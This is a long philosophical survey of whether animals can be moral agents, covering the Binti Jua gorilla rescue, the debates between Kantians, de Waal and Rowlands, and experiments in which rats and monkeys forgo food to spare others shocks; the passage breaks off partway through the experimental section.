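# Whether only humans are moral agents, and what that means for human duties toward animals

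## Moral agents, moral patients and three questions about animals

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and is responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example, and nearly all Western philosophers since Aristotle have thought them the only one. Many concluded from this that humans owe nothing directly to nonhuman animals (usually just called "animals" in writing on the subject). Since about the 1980s, a growing number of philosophers and biologists have challenged both views. Their case rests partly on experiments and field observation. It is also partly conceptual, because two people can agree on everything an ape does and still disagree about whether to call its behavior moral.

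A gorilla's rescue of a child at a zoo has become a stock example. On 16 August 1996 a three-year-old boy climbed the wall of the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo, outside Chicago, fell about seven metres and lost consciousness. Binti Jua, an eight-year-old western lowland gorilla, picked him up, cradled him and carried him to a door where rescuers could reach him, with her own infant clinging to her back. The boy recovered. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, gave her a medal. Schreuder's *Ape Evolves Into Hero For Humans* (1996) reported that by that autumn American outlets alone had run 700 newspaper and magazine stories and 2,000 television and radio segments about her, and that an admirer in Florida had written to "Madame Binti Jua, Heroine Gorilla".

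Primatologists were less surprised. Several who spoke to The Seattle Times for *Gentle Binti Just Did What Gorillas Do* (1996) thought the behaviour fairly predictable, since gorillas tend to approach a strange individual gently and out of curiosity, and a motionless child posed no threat. Binti Jua's history may also have mattered. Her mother had rejected her, so humans bottle-fed her and carried her in a sling. When she became pregnant, trainers gave her a gorilla doll to practise on and rewarded her for nurturing it. As soon as the boy landed, keepers signalled all seven gorillas to leave, and she carried him to the door she normally went out by. The signal may explain where she went, but not why she took the boy along. Later accounts credit Binti Jua with keeping the other gorillas away, but The Seattle Times reported at the time that the keepers did this with water hoses.

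The rescue was a moral act only if she registered that the boy was hurt or in need and acted for that reason, rather than because of the keepers' signal or an old habit of picking up small limp things. A machine that picked him up would have helped him just as much, but nobody would call the machine kind. Many philosophers would add a much more demanding condition, that she could ask herself whether she ought to help him.

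Hauser and Juhasz (2000), in *Morals, Apes, and Us*, doubted that anyone could establish even the modest version. They asked whether Binti Jua realised that the boy was unconscious, and whether she would have done the same for a conscious boy, a cat, a teddy bear or a bag of potato chips. They added that children do not fully grasp the difference between living and dead until they are almost ten, and that no ape has shown the mental sophistication of a ten-year-old. That bears on whether Binti Jua understood the boy's condition, but it is weak evidence against concern, since a four-year-old with a hazy idea of death can still be upset that a sibling is hurt. They are right, though, that a single incident with no comparison cases cannot show whether she acted from concern or habit.

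### Agents and patients

Most writers on animal ethics now use terms that owe a great deal to the American philosopher Tom Regan. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1983) defined moral agents as individuals who can use impartial moral principles to decide what, all things considered, they ought to do, and who can then freely choose whether to do it. Because they have these abilities, it is fair to hold them accountable. Moral patients lack these abilities. They "cannot do what is right, nor can they do what is wrong", but others can do right or wrong to them. In Regan's example, a brutal beating wrongs a child even if the child can do no wrong herself. A moral patient may cause suffering or death, and agents may have to use force to prevent it, but on Regan's account no one has acted wrongly.

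Regan reserved "moral patient" for beings that are not also moral agents. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) points out in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, that this is slightly awkward because most adult humans are both. It is easier to define a moral patient as any being whose interests matter morally for its own sake, whether or not it is also an agent.

On that usage, an ordinary adult human is both an agent and a patient. A newborn baby is a patient only, and so is an adult with advanced dementia. Regan also counted dogs, pigs and other mammals as patients only. Simoneau-Gilbert thinks that some animals are agents but still counts reptiles as patients only, because they feel pleasure and pain but researchers have not found them capable of empathy. Amoebae are plausibly neither, since they are, as Regan (2004) wrote in a new preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*,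 "in the world but not aware of it". The idea that something could be an agent without being a patient is more contested. Some philosophers have suggested artificial systems such as self-driving cars as examples, since these may act in morally significant ways and feel nothing.

Regan's definition of moral agency is demanding, and Binti Jua does not meet it, since nobody supposes that she consulted an impartial principle. But she may still have acted for a moral reason. The philosopher Mark Rowlands coined the term "moral subject" for a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons but is not responsible for its acts.

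### Three questions

Rowlands's category is useful even to people who think it is empty, because it separates matters that the question "are animals moral?" runs together.

The first question is whether any animal is motivated by moral reasons, which are considerations that count morally for or against an act, such as another's distress. The second is whether any animal is responsible for what it does, so that praise and blame would be fitting. The third is whether the answer to either question changes what humans owe animals.

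Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Rowlands thinks animals can act for moral reasons but are not responsible for what they do. Regan denied that animals were agents but held that they have the same right to respectful treatment as agents do. Kant agreed that animals were not agents but drew nearly the opposite conclusion about duties. So anyone who argues from "a gorilla cannot be blamed" to "a gorilla has no moral motives", or from there to "humans owe a gorilla nothing", needs an extra premise at each step, and people often leave it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026), a survey of the debate, lists as a common objection that it makes no sense to credit animals with a moral psychology if nobody will hold them responsible. That objection works only if having moral motives makes an animal responsible, which Rowlands denies.

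The word "moral" is sometimes a compliment, as in most of the press coverage of Binti Jua. Philosophers in this debate more often use it descriptively, for a psychology that engages with moral matters, whether well or badly. In this sense, a cruel man has a moral psychology. If some apes have one too, that is no reason to expect them to be nice, and an ape's niceness is only weak evidence that it has one.

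### Words for caring about others

The question about motives requires more precise terms, which psychologists and philosophers do not all use in the same way. These are the common meanings.

Emotional contagion is automatically coming to feel an emotion because another individual shows it, as when one baby's crying makes another cry. Empathy is the broader term for sharing, imagining or understanding what another feels, and many researchers count contagion as its most basic form. Some of the more complex forms involve mindreading, which means reasoning about what others want, believe or feel. Sympathy is concern for another's welfare, whether or not one shares the other's feeling. A nurse can be concerned for a panicking patient without panicking, and a person can vividly feel another's misery but have no sympathy because he thinks the other deserves it.

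Contagion is an awkward explanation of what Binti Jua did, because the boy was unconscious and showed no distress for her to catch. She may, however, have caught the alarm of the screaming spectators. Sympathy fits better, but it requires that she took his limpness as a sign that something was wrong, and nobody knows whether she did.

Altruism also has two meanings. Psychological altruism is helping another for the other's sake. Biological altruism is raising another's reproductive fitness, roughly its prospects of leaving offspring, while potentially lowering one's own. A mother who feeds her young out of concern for them is altruistic in the psychological sense but not the biological one, since her offspring are her reproductive success. An animal that helps an unrelated companion in order to get help back later may be altruistic biologically but not psychologically. Evolutionary explanations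 of helping therefore do not establish the helper's motive. The fact that kindness to infants spread because it led to more descendants is no reason to doubt the sincerity of a particular mother, human or gorilla.

### Morgan's canon

Two accounts of a motive often fit the same behaviour. Many researchers then apply Morgan's canon. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan formulated this rule in the 1890s, and under it researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher psychological process if a lower one would explain it. Applied to Binti Jua, the canon favours explaining her behaviour by the doll, the rewards and the exit signal rather than by concern for the boy. The rule is useful because people readily see human feelings in animals, as the 2,000 broadcast segments about a heroine gorilla suggest.

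Some comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, criticize the canon. Simoneau-Gilbert reports two of their complaints, that it is unclear what makes one process "higher" than another and that the rule may hold back research. The canon can also bias results. A researcher can credit an animal with sympathy it lacks or miss sympathy it has, and the canon guards only against the first error. If researchers keep applying it to evidence that can be explained with or without sympathy, they will build up a literature in which animals never show sympathy. This will look like a discovery, though it is partly a product of the rule. People do not usually apply the rule to themselves. Philosophers still debate whether humans are ever psychological altruists, but few would insist on ruling out training and habit before saying that a firefighter acted out of concern.

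"Lower" does not always mean "simpler" either. The deflationary account of the rescue relies on a hand-reared infancy, a doll, a signal and a gorilla's ordinary curiosity, and it still has to explain why she picked the boy up. Concern would explain that with one assumption, although a more ambitious one. Her rearing is also weak evidence against concern by itself. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *When Animals Act Human, Watch Out* (1996) mocked the idea that she had merely acquired her tenderness from humans. It had a fair point, because children acquire much of their compassion from the people who raise them, and it is still compassion. The primatologist Frans de Waal has gone further and defended anthropomorphism, the practice of describing animals in human terms. According to the Association for Psychological Science's lecture summary, *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*,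 he told the audience that he knew of no human emotion without a parallel in animals.

Videos of laughing gorillas are too little evidence for such a sweeping claim. The canon seems to be a good reason to run the comparison with the teddy bear, but a much weaker basis for a conclusion when nobody has run it.

### Three positions

Better experiments would narrow the disagreement about Binti Jua's motives but would not end the disagreement about morality, which has three main positions.

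The traditional view is that morality is uniquely human. Its modern defenders include the philosophers Christine Korsgaard, Philip Kitcher and Beth Dixon and the biologist Francisco Ayala. Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks the essence of morality is judging what one ought to do and acting on that judgement. She considers sympathy, even when it is real, to be something else.

Others hold that animals are proto-moral, meaning that they have capacities, especially sympathy, from which human morality grew but which fall short of it. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin called the moral sense by far the most important difference between humans and "the lower animals", but he thought the difference in mind was one of degree. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed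 far enough. He thought other animals lacked the ability to compare their past and future actions and motives and to approve or disapprove of them.

De Waal, who spent decades watching chimpanzees and other primates, developed this view. *Morality and the Social Instincts* (de Waal, 2005) argued for continuity between humans and other primates, and he later described morality as a tower with three levels. Moral sentiments such as empathy and a sense of fairness are at the bottom, social pressure to keep to the group's rules is in the middle, and judgement and reasoning are at the top. Other social animals share much of the lower two levels, but the top may be unique to humans. He was "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'" because he saw little evidence that animals judge acts that do not affect themselves. He still thought animals had some sense of "ought", and *Natural normativity*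 (de Waal, 2014) maintained that they treat their social relationships as having a standard to live up to.

The remaining position is that some animals are moral. Steve Sapontzis, David DeGrazia and Evelyn Pluhar defended versions of it in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Wild Justice* (2009), Marc Bekoff, who studies animal behaviour, and the philosopher Jessica Pierce argued that morality is a set of behaviours that regulate life within a group, so wolves have one morality and chimpanzees another. Simoneau-Gilbert holds that some animals are moral agents, though to a much lesser degree than most humans. Rowlands is harder to place, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with those who grant animals a moral psychology, while Simoneau-Gilbert groups him with Korsgaard, among those who deny that animals are agents. Both are right, since the first grouping is based on whether animals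 can act for moral reasons and the second on whether they are responsible for what they do.

De Waal and Korsgaard argued directly with each other, but his claim concerned where morality came from and hers concerns what it is. He complained that she had climbed to the top of the tower and declared the rest of the building irrelevant. Yet Korsgaard can accept everything he believed about how morality evolved and still reserve the word "morality" for the top floor. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick suspects that the two camps have largely been talking past each other. Suppose perfect tests had shown that Binti Jua would carry an injured child to safety out of concern, but would leave a teddy bear where it lay. De Waal would have had more evidence for his account of how morality evolved, while Korsgaard would have asked whether the gorilla could step back from her concern and consider whether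 to act on it.

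## Whether acting morally requires reflecting on one's reasons

Korsgaard's question about the gorilla goes back to Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant imagined a man who needs money and can borrow it only by promising to repay it, which he knows he will never do. The man wants to make the promise, but he still has enough conscience to ask himself whether he may. He sees that if everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them. Kant thought that people are moral beings because they can ask this kind of question and act on the answer, regardless of how they feel about the people involved.

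Kant also described a man who helps people because he enjoys seeing them happy. He thought this man deserved praise and encouragement, but that his help had no true moral worth, because he was following an inclination that happened to lead him to do the right thing. The same warmth could lead him to lie to the police for a friend. Experiments on sympathy could at best show that some animals resemble this man, so a Kantian can accept all their results and still deny that animals are moral agents.

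In a 2006 reply to de Waal, Korsgaard distinguished having a motive from being aware of it. Mark Rowlands (2012) quotes the central passage in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a Spanish-language summary of his book on animal morality. Korsgaard wrote that an animal acting on instinct is conscious of the thing it fears or wants, and conscious of it as something to flee or pursue, so she does not think of animals as machines. A rational animal is also conscious that it fears or wants the thing, and that this inclines it to act. This lets a person ask whether she should do what she feels like doing. Korsgaard called asking this and acting on the answer "normative self-government", and she located the essence of morality in this ability rather than in altruism.

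Korsgaard wrote that the ability to reflect on one's reasons is probably unique to humans. The "probably" matters because her definition alone excludes no species. Some animals have a little metacognition, or awareness of their own mental states. Monkeys and dolphins, for instance, seem to track how uncertain they are. But asking whether one ought to want a reward requires much more than knowing that one is unsure of an answer.

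Korsgaard called morality "a break with our animal past", though she did not think it came from outside nature. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she credits Darwin with at least trying to explain how the capacity for morality evolved, but finds his explanation, and the philosophy of moral feeling he drew on, unsatisfactory. Borrowing from Nietzsche and Freud, she speculates that moral motivation began when the instincts of dominance turned inward. Roughly, a creature that had once obeyed a stronger animal came to give orders to itself. Her claim about what morality is does not depend on this speculation.

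### Feelings that need correcting

Like Kantians, Aristotle asks for reflection. He remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that anyone can get angry or give money away, but that it is hard to do so with the right person, to the right degree, at the right time and for the right purpose. He thought an act expresses a virtue only if the agent knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. Rowlands takes this to mean that she must recognise the act as, say, kind, and do it because it is kind. He opens his paper with Grace, a wild elephant who tried to lift a dying matriarch from another family and then stood beside her for an hour. On Aristotle's account, Grace was virtuous only if she knew she was being kind and thought the matriarch a fitting recipient.

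According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beth Dixon allowed in 2008 that animals can have compassion in a "thin", non-moral sense, in which they feel for another and want to help. On her account, moral compassion also includes a judgement about whether the feeling is properly directed, for instance whether the other deserves kindness. A juror moved by a swindler's tears can ask whether the victims have a better claim on her pity. Dixon thinks animals cannot make such judgements.

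It is more surprising that Hume and Adam Smith, like Kant, tied morality to reflection, because both based it on feeling. Hume thought people first approve of kindness because they share the pleasure it gives to those close to them, and he thought animals share feelings in a similar way. But people feel more for a friend than for a stranger, so he said they should correct for this by taking a "general point of view" before calling a character good or bad. He concluded that animals have no sense of virtue or vice. Smith thought people should judge by imagining how an impartial observer would feel.

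Hume's demand, however, applies only to the person who judges a character. In his view, the motive being judged, such as benevolence toward a child, must exist before anyone thinks of it as virtuous. A Humean could therefore hold that no animal has ever judged anything to be good, but that some animals have motives an impartial human judge would approve of. Hume would consider Kant's cheerful helper a nearly ideal example of moral action, though Kant considers it a second-rate one.

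### De Waal's tower

Before his exchange with Korsgaard, de Waal had already objected in the 1990s to reserving the word "morality" for reflective reasoning, the top of the tower. He argued from parsimony. A chimpanzee that strokes the victim of an attack and a person who picks up a crying child do similar things, and the two species are closely related. Attributing the chimpanzee's act to instinct and the person's to moral decency requires two explanations where one might do. Unlike Morgan's canon, which favours the lower process in the animal, de Waal's argument favours the same process in both species. He added that people reflect before acting less often than they like to think, since they seem better at explaining their behaviour afterwards than at considering it beforehand.

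This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that human kindness mostly comes from reflection, but Korsgaard does not have to think so. She can agree that the person picking up the child acts from sympathy, as the chimpanzee may, and add that the person could also ask whether she should. Capacities such as sympathy do not count as morality merely because moral reflection depends on them, just as breathing is not a simple form of speech even though nobody can speak without it.

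Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality*, argues that the dispute is largely over a word. He points out that the parties mostly agree about what animals do, and even about which psychological capacities the behaviour reveals, but disagree about the standard an animal would have to meet. Some treat morality as a natural kind, a grouping that exists whatever people choose to call it, as gold does. They ask which mental capacities belong together, how they evolved and which species have them. Others, as philosophers usually do, analyse the concept to work out what has to be true of anyone who acts morally. De Waal's research clearly suits the first project, and Korsgaard's essay reads like an example of the second. Neither project can settle the other's questions, such as how consolation evolved or what the concept of morality requires. Fitzpatrick thinks that even the argument among those who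 look for a natural kind is mostly about terminology. He would rather ask whether a species has particular, closely defined mechanisms.

That is sensible advice for someone planning an experiment, but the choice of standard is not a matter of taste, because any standard for apes also determines which humans qualify, and some of the results are hard to accept. Korsgaard uses reflective self-government both to explain why moral obligations bind anyone at all and to decide who has a moral psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection, from Fitzpatrick among others, that she could be right about the first and wrong about the second. Most people were convinced that murder is wrong long before they could justify it, if they ever could. If humans can have moral attitudes without the abilities that philosophers use to justify them, it is unclear why animals could not.

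### Rowlands on scrutiny and control

Rowlands challenges Korsgaard over the concept of a moral motive. He imagines that his wife, tired of the mess, has secretly hypnotised him to feel an irresistible desire to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". The desire is a real motive and explains why he mops, but he deserves no credit for mopping. Someone can therefore be moved by a motive without being responsible for it, and Rowlands asks why philosophers refuse to separate the two when the motive is moral.

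He traces the refusal to a chain of reasoning that he finds in both Aristotle and Kant. To illustrate it, he imagines a man whose motives are all hidden from him. The man steps back when a bus speeds toward him and has no idea what made him do it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A creature that cannot scrutinise its motives has no control over them.
2. If it has no control over them, it makes no sense to say that it ought to act on them or resist them, because "ought" implies "can".
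3. A moral motive is precisely one that a creature ought to act on, if the motive is good, or resist, if it is bad.

A creature that cannot scrutinise its motives has no moral motives, because its motives push it about, as Rowlands puts it, like a cork on the ocean.

Rowlands argues against the claim that reflecting on one's reasons gives control. His main character, Myshkin, named after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, hates to see suffering, delights in other people's happiness and spends his life helping them, but he cannot ask whether his feelings are appropriate. Rowlands then adds Marlow, named after Conrad's narrator, who examines everything and nearly always reaches the right moral conclusion. Marlow independently endorses what Myshkin feels and does in every situation. Myshkin's motives are therefore good, but a critic can say that he gets things right by luck. So Rowlands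 supposes that an unconscious process in Myshkin, a "moral module", produces the right feelings as reliably as Marlow's deliberation does. The only remaining difference is that Marlow is aware of his reasons, so if reflection gives control, this awareness must provide it.

Rowlands does not think the experience of deliberating can do so, because feeling in control is different from being in control. He compares Myshkin with people who have blindsight. After damage to the visual cortex, they report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess where objects are better than chance would allow. Rowlands imagines a man with perfected blindsight who catches baseballs and walks around furniture while reporting only hunches. He thinks it would be odd to deny that this man sees, and just as odd to deny that Myshkin has moral motives.

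The ability to form higher-order thoughts, which are thoughts about his own motives, might give Marlow control over them. Rowlands doubts this partly on empirical grounds. Some psychologists, known as situationists, think that people's evaluations depend heavily on circumstances they barely notice. Marlow might condemn a cruel impulse at home but excuse it as a guard at Abu Ghraib. Rowlands's main objection would hold even if the situationists were wrong. Scrutiny seemed necessary because motives can control a creature. But Marlow's verdicts on his motives are also mental events with causes, and in Rowlands's words "we can be motivated to evaluate our motivations in one way rather than another". So if Myshkin is at the mercy of his motives, Marlow is also at the mercy of his verdicts. Thoughts about those verdicts would raise the same problem. In the English book, Rowlands calls the belief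 that something special happens at the higher level the "myth of the meta".

The regress argument seems right as an objection to complete control, but it is less successful against a modest Kantian who claims only that reflection gives us some control. A proofreader makes mistakes, but a text she has checked usually has fewer errors, and she can help without an infinite series of proofreaders checking her work. Likewise, Marlow's second look can catch a bad motive even though it has causes of its own. Rowlands also concedes that his argument directly shows only that higher-order thought is not sufficient for moral motivation. He infers that it is probably not necessary either, because it seems to be the wrong sort of thing to produce such motivation. This inference is weaker than the regress argument itself, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire.

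*Moral Animals?*, Dan Hooley's review of the book, raises a different difficulty. Someone could accept the regress and conclude that humans have no moral motives either, so Rowlands needs an account of moral motives and responsibility that does without control. He bases responsibility on understanding, so that a person is a moral agent to the extent that she understands what she is doing, what will probably follow and how to evaluate it. Hooley's counterexample is an addict who understands all of this perfectly but can barely stop herself. Many people would doubt that she is fully responsible, which suggests that the account should include some control. One could reply that scrutiny gives control in some way that nobody can yet explain. Hooley prefers to look for a better account of control, and suspects that many animals would have some control under it. Rowlands describes how his dog Hugo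 holds back some of his desires when they conflict with concern for others. If holding back desires is enough for control, control does not require reflection.

Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars defend reflection in another way. They hold that a creature has reasons only if it takes part in the practice of giving them, as Marlow does when he says that he helped because someone was in pain. Rowlands replies that this is circular. A practice consists of actions, and the intention behind an action makes it that action rather than another. Intentions already have content, so the practice cannot be the original source of mental states' content.

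### Emotions that track what is bad

Rowlands bases his positive account on the ways an emotion can go wrong. Suppose a man is indignant because he believes a colleague snubbed him. He may have the facts wrong, because she never noticed him. Or she did snub him, but he had behaved so badly at their last meeting that she was entitled to. His indignation is then misplaced, because it fits the situation only if she did wrong. For Rowlands, an emotion is morally laden when some moral claim must be true for the emotion not to be misplaced. The man need not have this claim in mind, or even be able to understand it. Compassion for an injured animal is similarly misplaced unless the animal's suffering is bad, and a creature can feel compassion without having a concept of badness.

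On this view, acting for a moral reason requires three things. The creature's emotions must be sensitive to what makes a situation good or bad, so that, for example, it would not have felt the emotion if nobody had been suffering. The sensitivity must be correct, meaning that an ideal judge such as Marlow would endorse the response. And the sensitivity must come from a reliable mechanism, not luck.

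In experiments, rats have opened a door to let a soaked and struggling companion out of the water. A rat might do this because its companion's distress spreads to it by emotional contagion and it feels an urge to act. Contagion in rats usually responds to distress in other rats, so one can say that the rat's bad feeling is about its companion's distress, much as a fear can be about a snake. That distress is in fact bad, and an ideal judge would want it relieved. If the same mechanism reliably produces the urge to help, the rat opens the door because its companion is in distress. Rowlands counts this as a moral reason, although the rat never thinks that distress is bad and could not wonder whether it ought to help.

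The philosopher Susana Monsó argues that a creature can act morally without knowing that others have minds. Many philosophers assume it cannot, since it would not understand that it affects others' welfare. Monsó thinks a much simpler form of empathy, which she calls minimal moral empathy, is enough. The animal detects signs of distress in another's behaviour, such as squealing or thrashing, and a reliable mechanism makes it feel distress at that behaviour. This feeling moves it to respond, and it does not have to attribute any feeling to the other. Fitzpatrick notes that if she is right, research on whether animals read minds will not settle whether they can be moral.

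Rowlands and Monsó need the rat's distress to be directed at the other rat, and a correlation between the two rats' distress is too little to establish that. A rat that merely finds squealing unpleasant and opens the door to stop the noise would also stay put if its companion were calm, and would free a distressed companion just as reliably. Yet it resembles a man who rocks a crying baby only because he wants to sleep. What the rat does when it has another way to escape the noise would be better evidence. If it leaves and seems content, its concern was for itself. Requiring reflection would avoid this problem but has a serious drawback, because it would also exclude a rat that really was concerned for its companion.

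In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, a thesis at York University in Toronto, Rebecca Ring objects that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons without acting for them. To act for a reason, she argues, an individual must be able to keep track of it, and the action must be governed by norms. A sunflower, for example, responds to light but does not act for the reason that there is light. Ring does not side with Korsgaard, however. She thinks Rowlands has confused moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at. In her view, some animals have social practices with norms about harm and sharing, and individuals who act intentionally within these practices are responsible agents.

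Rowlands argues that nothing in the concept of a moral subject rules out animals. He treats whether any animal is one as an empirical question, and does not claim to have shown that any particular animal is. Jessica Pierce, in *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of his book, agrees with him about reflection but finds it odd that a book on the subject discusses so few animals.

### Children, disability and unthinking rescue

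Both sides must account for humans who reflect little or not at all. A two-year-old who brings her own blanket to her crying brother cannot ask whether his crying is a good reason to give it up, so by Korsgaard's standard nothing about the act is moral yet. Researchers have found that infants prefer characters who help to characters who hinder, well before they can reflect in any elaborate way, and some describe this as a rudimentary moral sense. A preference for helpers need not include the thought that hindering is wrong, so these findings alone do not refute Korsgaard, though the toddler's act is harder to dismiss as a counterexample.

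A Kantian can answer that the child is learning. Her parents ask her how she would like it if someone took her blanket, and they speak to her as someone who will one day be able to answer. This is a good way to bring her up, but it doesn't explain what moved her to fetch the blanket. If it was concern for her brother, what she will be able to do at fifteen makes no difference. Rowlands can say that she acted for a moral reason and that nobody should hold her responsible for it.

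Rowlands also cites the 1993 murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in Merseyside, who admitted having planned to kill a child. Rowlands thinks that boys of ten fall short of the scrutiny that Kantians require, but that these boys' motives were still evil. This example is weaker than that of the two-year-old, because most ten-year-olds can ask whether they ought to do something, and an English court convicted the two boys of murder. A Kantian could agree that their motives were evil and say that they were old enough to know it.

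We cannot describe adults with severe cognitive disabilities as people who will later reflect on their reasons. A man who has never been able to explain or question his feelings might stroke his carer's hand when she looks sad. The people around him would call this kindness, in the usual sense of the word. A Kantian can insist that denying him moral agency neither insults him nor reduces what others owe him. That may be true, but it does not explain why his motive differs in kind from the carer's when she comforts him. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that even many adults without a disability arguably do not meet Korsgaard's standard.

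Rowlands's view also has trouble accounting for this man. If he is only a moral subject, praising or blaming him is never appropriate. But people who live with someone with an intellectual disability often expect things of him. They may reasonably be annoyed when he grabs another person's dinner and pleased when he waits, yet excuse him entirely in a situation that confuses him. Some philosophers now argue that agency can depend on the social setting in this way, so that the same child or adult is responsible in some situations and not in others.

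Critics who think Kantians over-intellectualise morality often use the example of a rescuer. A woman sees a stranger fall from a railway platform and jumps down after him. She later says that she did not think before jumping. Nobody admires her less for that, and some people would admire her less if she had first checked whether she had a duty.

The natural Kantian reply is that she could have stopped to think. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, makes a similar argument, although he agrees with Rowlands that animals can be morally motivated. Much human behaviour is habitual and automatic, and he finds that it resembles the moral behaviour of animals in important ways. He argues that humans are still responsible for their habits because they can deliberately intervene in them. Animals can also interrupt their habits, but not deliberately, so he concludes that they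 are not responsible for them.

This seems a good account of why the woman deserves credit and a dog that drags a child from a river may not, but it is less clear that it explains what moved her. If she never used her ability to reflect, then concern for the stranger sent her onto the track, and an animal might have that concern too. The Kantian has a good reply, which is often overlooked. An ability can shape what someone does even when she doesn't use it, as a lifeguard affects a swim in which nobody needs saving. Had the woman seen that jumping would cause the train to hit someone else, she might have stopped herself. Her judgement would have limited what she did out of concern, while a dog's concern has no such limits, or far cruder ones. Korsgaard and Rowlands disagree about whether this difference means that only her motive is moral, or just that she is more reliable than the dog.

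### Agency by degrees

Simoneau-Gilbert rejects the premise, shared by Korsgaard and most traditional philosophers, that a being either reaches the threshold for moral agency or does not. She argues that moral agency rests on epistemic capacities, which give an individual access to moral facts, and self-control capacities, which let it act on them. Both kinds can be intellectual or emotional. Guilt, for example, may help a person see that an act was wrong and avoid repeating it. Each capacity comes in more and less sophisticated forms, and an individual can be strong in one and weak in another. If moral agency is made up of such capacities, it would be strange for it to appear all at once.

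She thinks that even emotional contagion belongs among the epistemic capacities, because an animal or infant that suffers along with another gains access to the badness of that suffering. Animals that also recognise when someone causes suffering on purpose have access to part of what makes this wrong. They would count as moral agents to a small degree, and a two-year-old would count to a degree that rises with age. This makes it much easier to describe the child and the man who strokes his carer's hand, since nobody has to classify them simply as agents or non-agents.

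Part of her disagreement with Rowlands is about words. She separates moral agency from moral responsibility, whereas he defines an agent as someone who is responsible, so some of her minor agents would be his moral subjects. Rowlands also accepts that moral agency comes in degrees. According to Hooley, he thinks it increases with understanding, so a typical child is less of an agent than a typical adult. But he keeps a threshold of understanding below which it is wrong to hold anyone responsible, and he places all nonhuman animals below it.

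A Kantian can accept that people reflect more or less well and more or less often, and that children acquire the ability gradually, so there need be no exact age at which a child becomes a moral agent. A rat could still have no moral agency at all. Reading also comes in degrees, and children learn it slowly, but an animal that cannot recognise a single letter has no ability to read. If moral agency requires the ability to ask whether one ought to act on a motive, then a creature without that ability is not a moral agent to any degree, however warm its feelings are.

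Simoneau-Gilbert's best answer is that agency has more than one component, so a creature that entirely lacks one can still have the others. This is persuasive if sympathy and restraint are themselves parts of moral agency, but not if they are only what reflection works on. Children suggest that they are parts of it. The two-year-old with the blanket already does something her parents praise as kind, and learning to reflect will change how she judges her kindness more than it changes what kindness is. A gradual view therefore seems to describe human development better, but it doesn't establish how far any particular animal has developed. A rat that opens the door only to stop the squealing has not begun to develop moral agency.

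## Experiments on helping others and refusing to harm them

An animal that helps a companion in trouble may be concerned for it. But the companion's distress may also upset the helper, which may only want that feeling to stop, like a rat that opens a door to end the squealing. Or the helper may want company. In the right circumstances these motives would lead to different behaviour. An animal that wants company should open the door even for a comfortable companion, but lose interest if the two will stay apart afterwards. An animal that wants relief should walk away if it can get out of sight and earshot. An animal that cares about the other should help rather than walk away, even if the other then leaves. Since 2011 researchers have done a lot to test the wish for company but less to separate relief from concern, although that distinction matters more for the question of whether animals have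 moral motives.

### Giving up food to spare another a shock

In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and then paired the presses with an electric shock to a neighbouring rat. The rats stopped pressing, according to *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* (2023), a review of research on prosocial behaviour. In 1964 Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris gave rhesus monkeys a similar choice. A monkey could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey a painful shock, or leave the chain alone and go hungry. Simoneau-Gilbert reports that most of the monkeys went without the food. One refused to eat for five days and another for twelve.

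A monkey that goes hungry for twelve days must have a strong motive, but we can infer little about the motive from its strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the monkeys may have found another monkey's reaction to the shock more unpleasant than hunger. A wish for company is a less plausible explanation, since the other monkey was present whether or not the hungry monkey pulled the chain.

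In experiments with a single lever, a rat may also press less often because its neighbour's squeals frighten it and it freezes, whatever it feels about the neighbour. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* by giving each rat two levers. Both delivered one sugar pellet, but one needed about twice as much force. The researchers first gave the rat four shocks in the compartment its neighbour would later occupy, because earlier work had found that rats react more to another's pain after feeling something like it themselves. They then recorded which lever the rat preferred over 20 free choices. For the next three days, pressing that lever also gave the neighbour a one-second shock to the feet.

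Nine of the 24 rats clearly moved away from the lever, and cut their use of it by between 25% and 80%. Males and females behaved alike. The team also ran the test with variations:

| Version | Rats tested | Rats that clearly switched |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred lever shocks a cagemate | 24 | 9 |
| Neither lever shocks anyone | 14 | 1 |
| Cagemate gets shocks whichever lever the rat presses | 8 | 0 |
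| Preferred lever shocks a stranger | 12 | 2 |
| Rat has had no shocks of its own beforehand | 14 | 2 |
| Shock lever gives two pellets, the other gives one | 7 | 3 |
| Shock lever gives three pellets, the other gives one | 11 | 0 |

The eight rats in the third version witnessed about as much distress as the others, but none of them switched levers. So a neighbour's suffering changes which lever a rat presses only if the rat connects the suffering with the lever, which makes general fright an unlikely explanation. In the versions with extra food, some rats would give up one pellet out of two, but none would give up two out of three. This doesn't identify the motive, because a concerned rat and a rat that wants quiet could both limit how much food they give up.

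The extra force is less impressive because about a quarter of the rats preferred the stiffer lever to begin with, so switching saved them work. Habit mattered too. The team trained another 21 rats for about 480 more trials, until they had a firm preference, and this group showed no significant switching.

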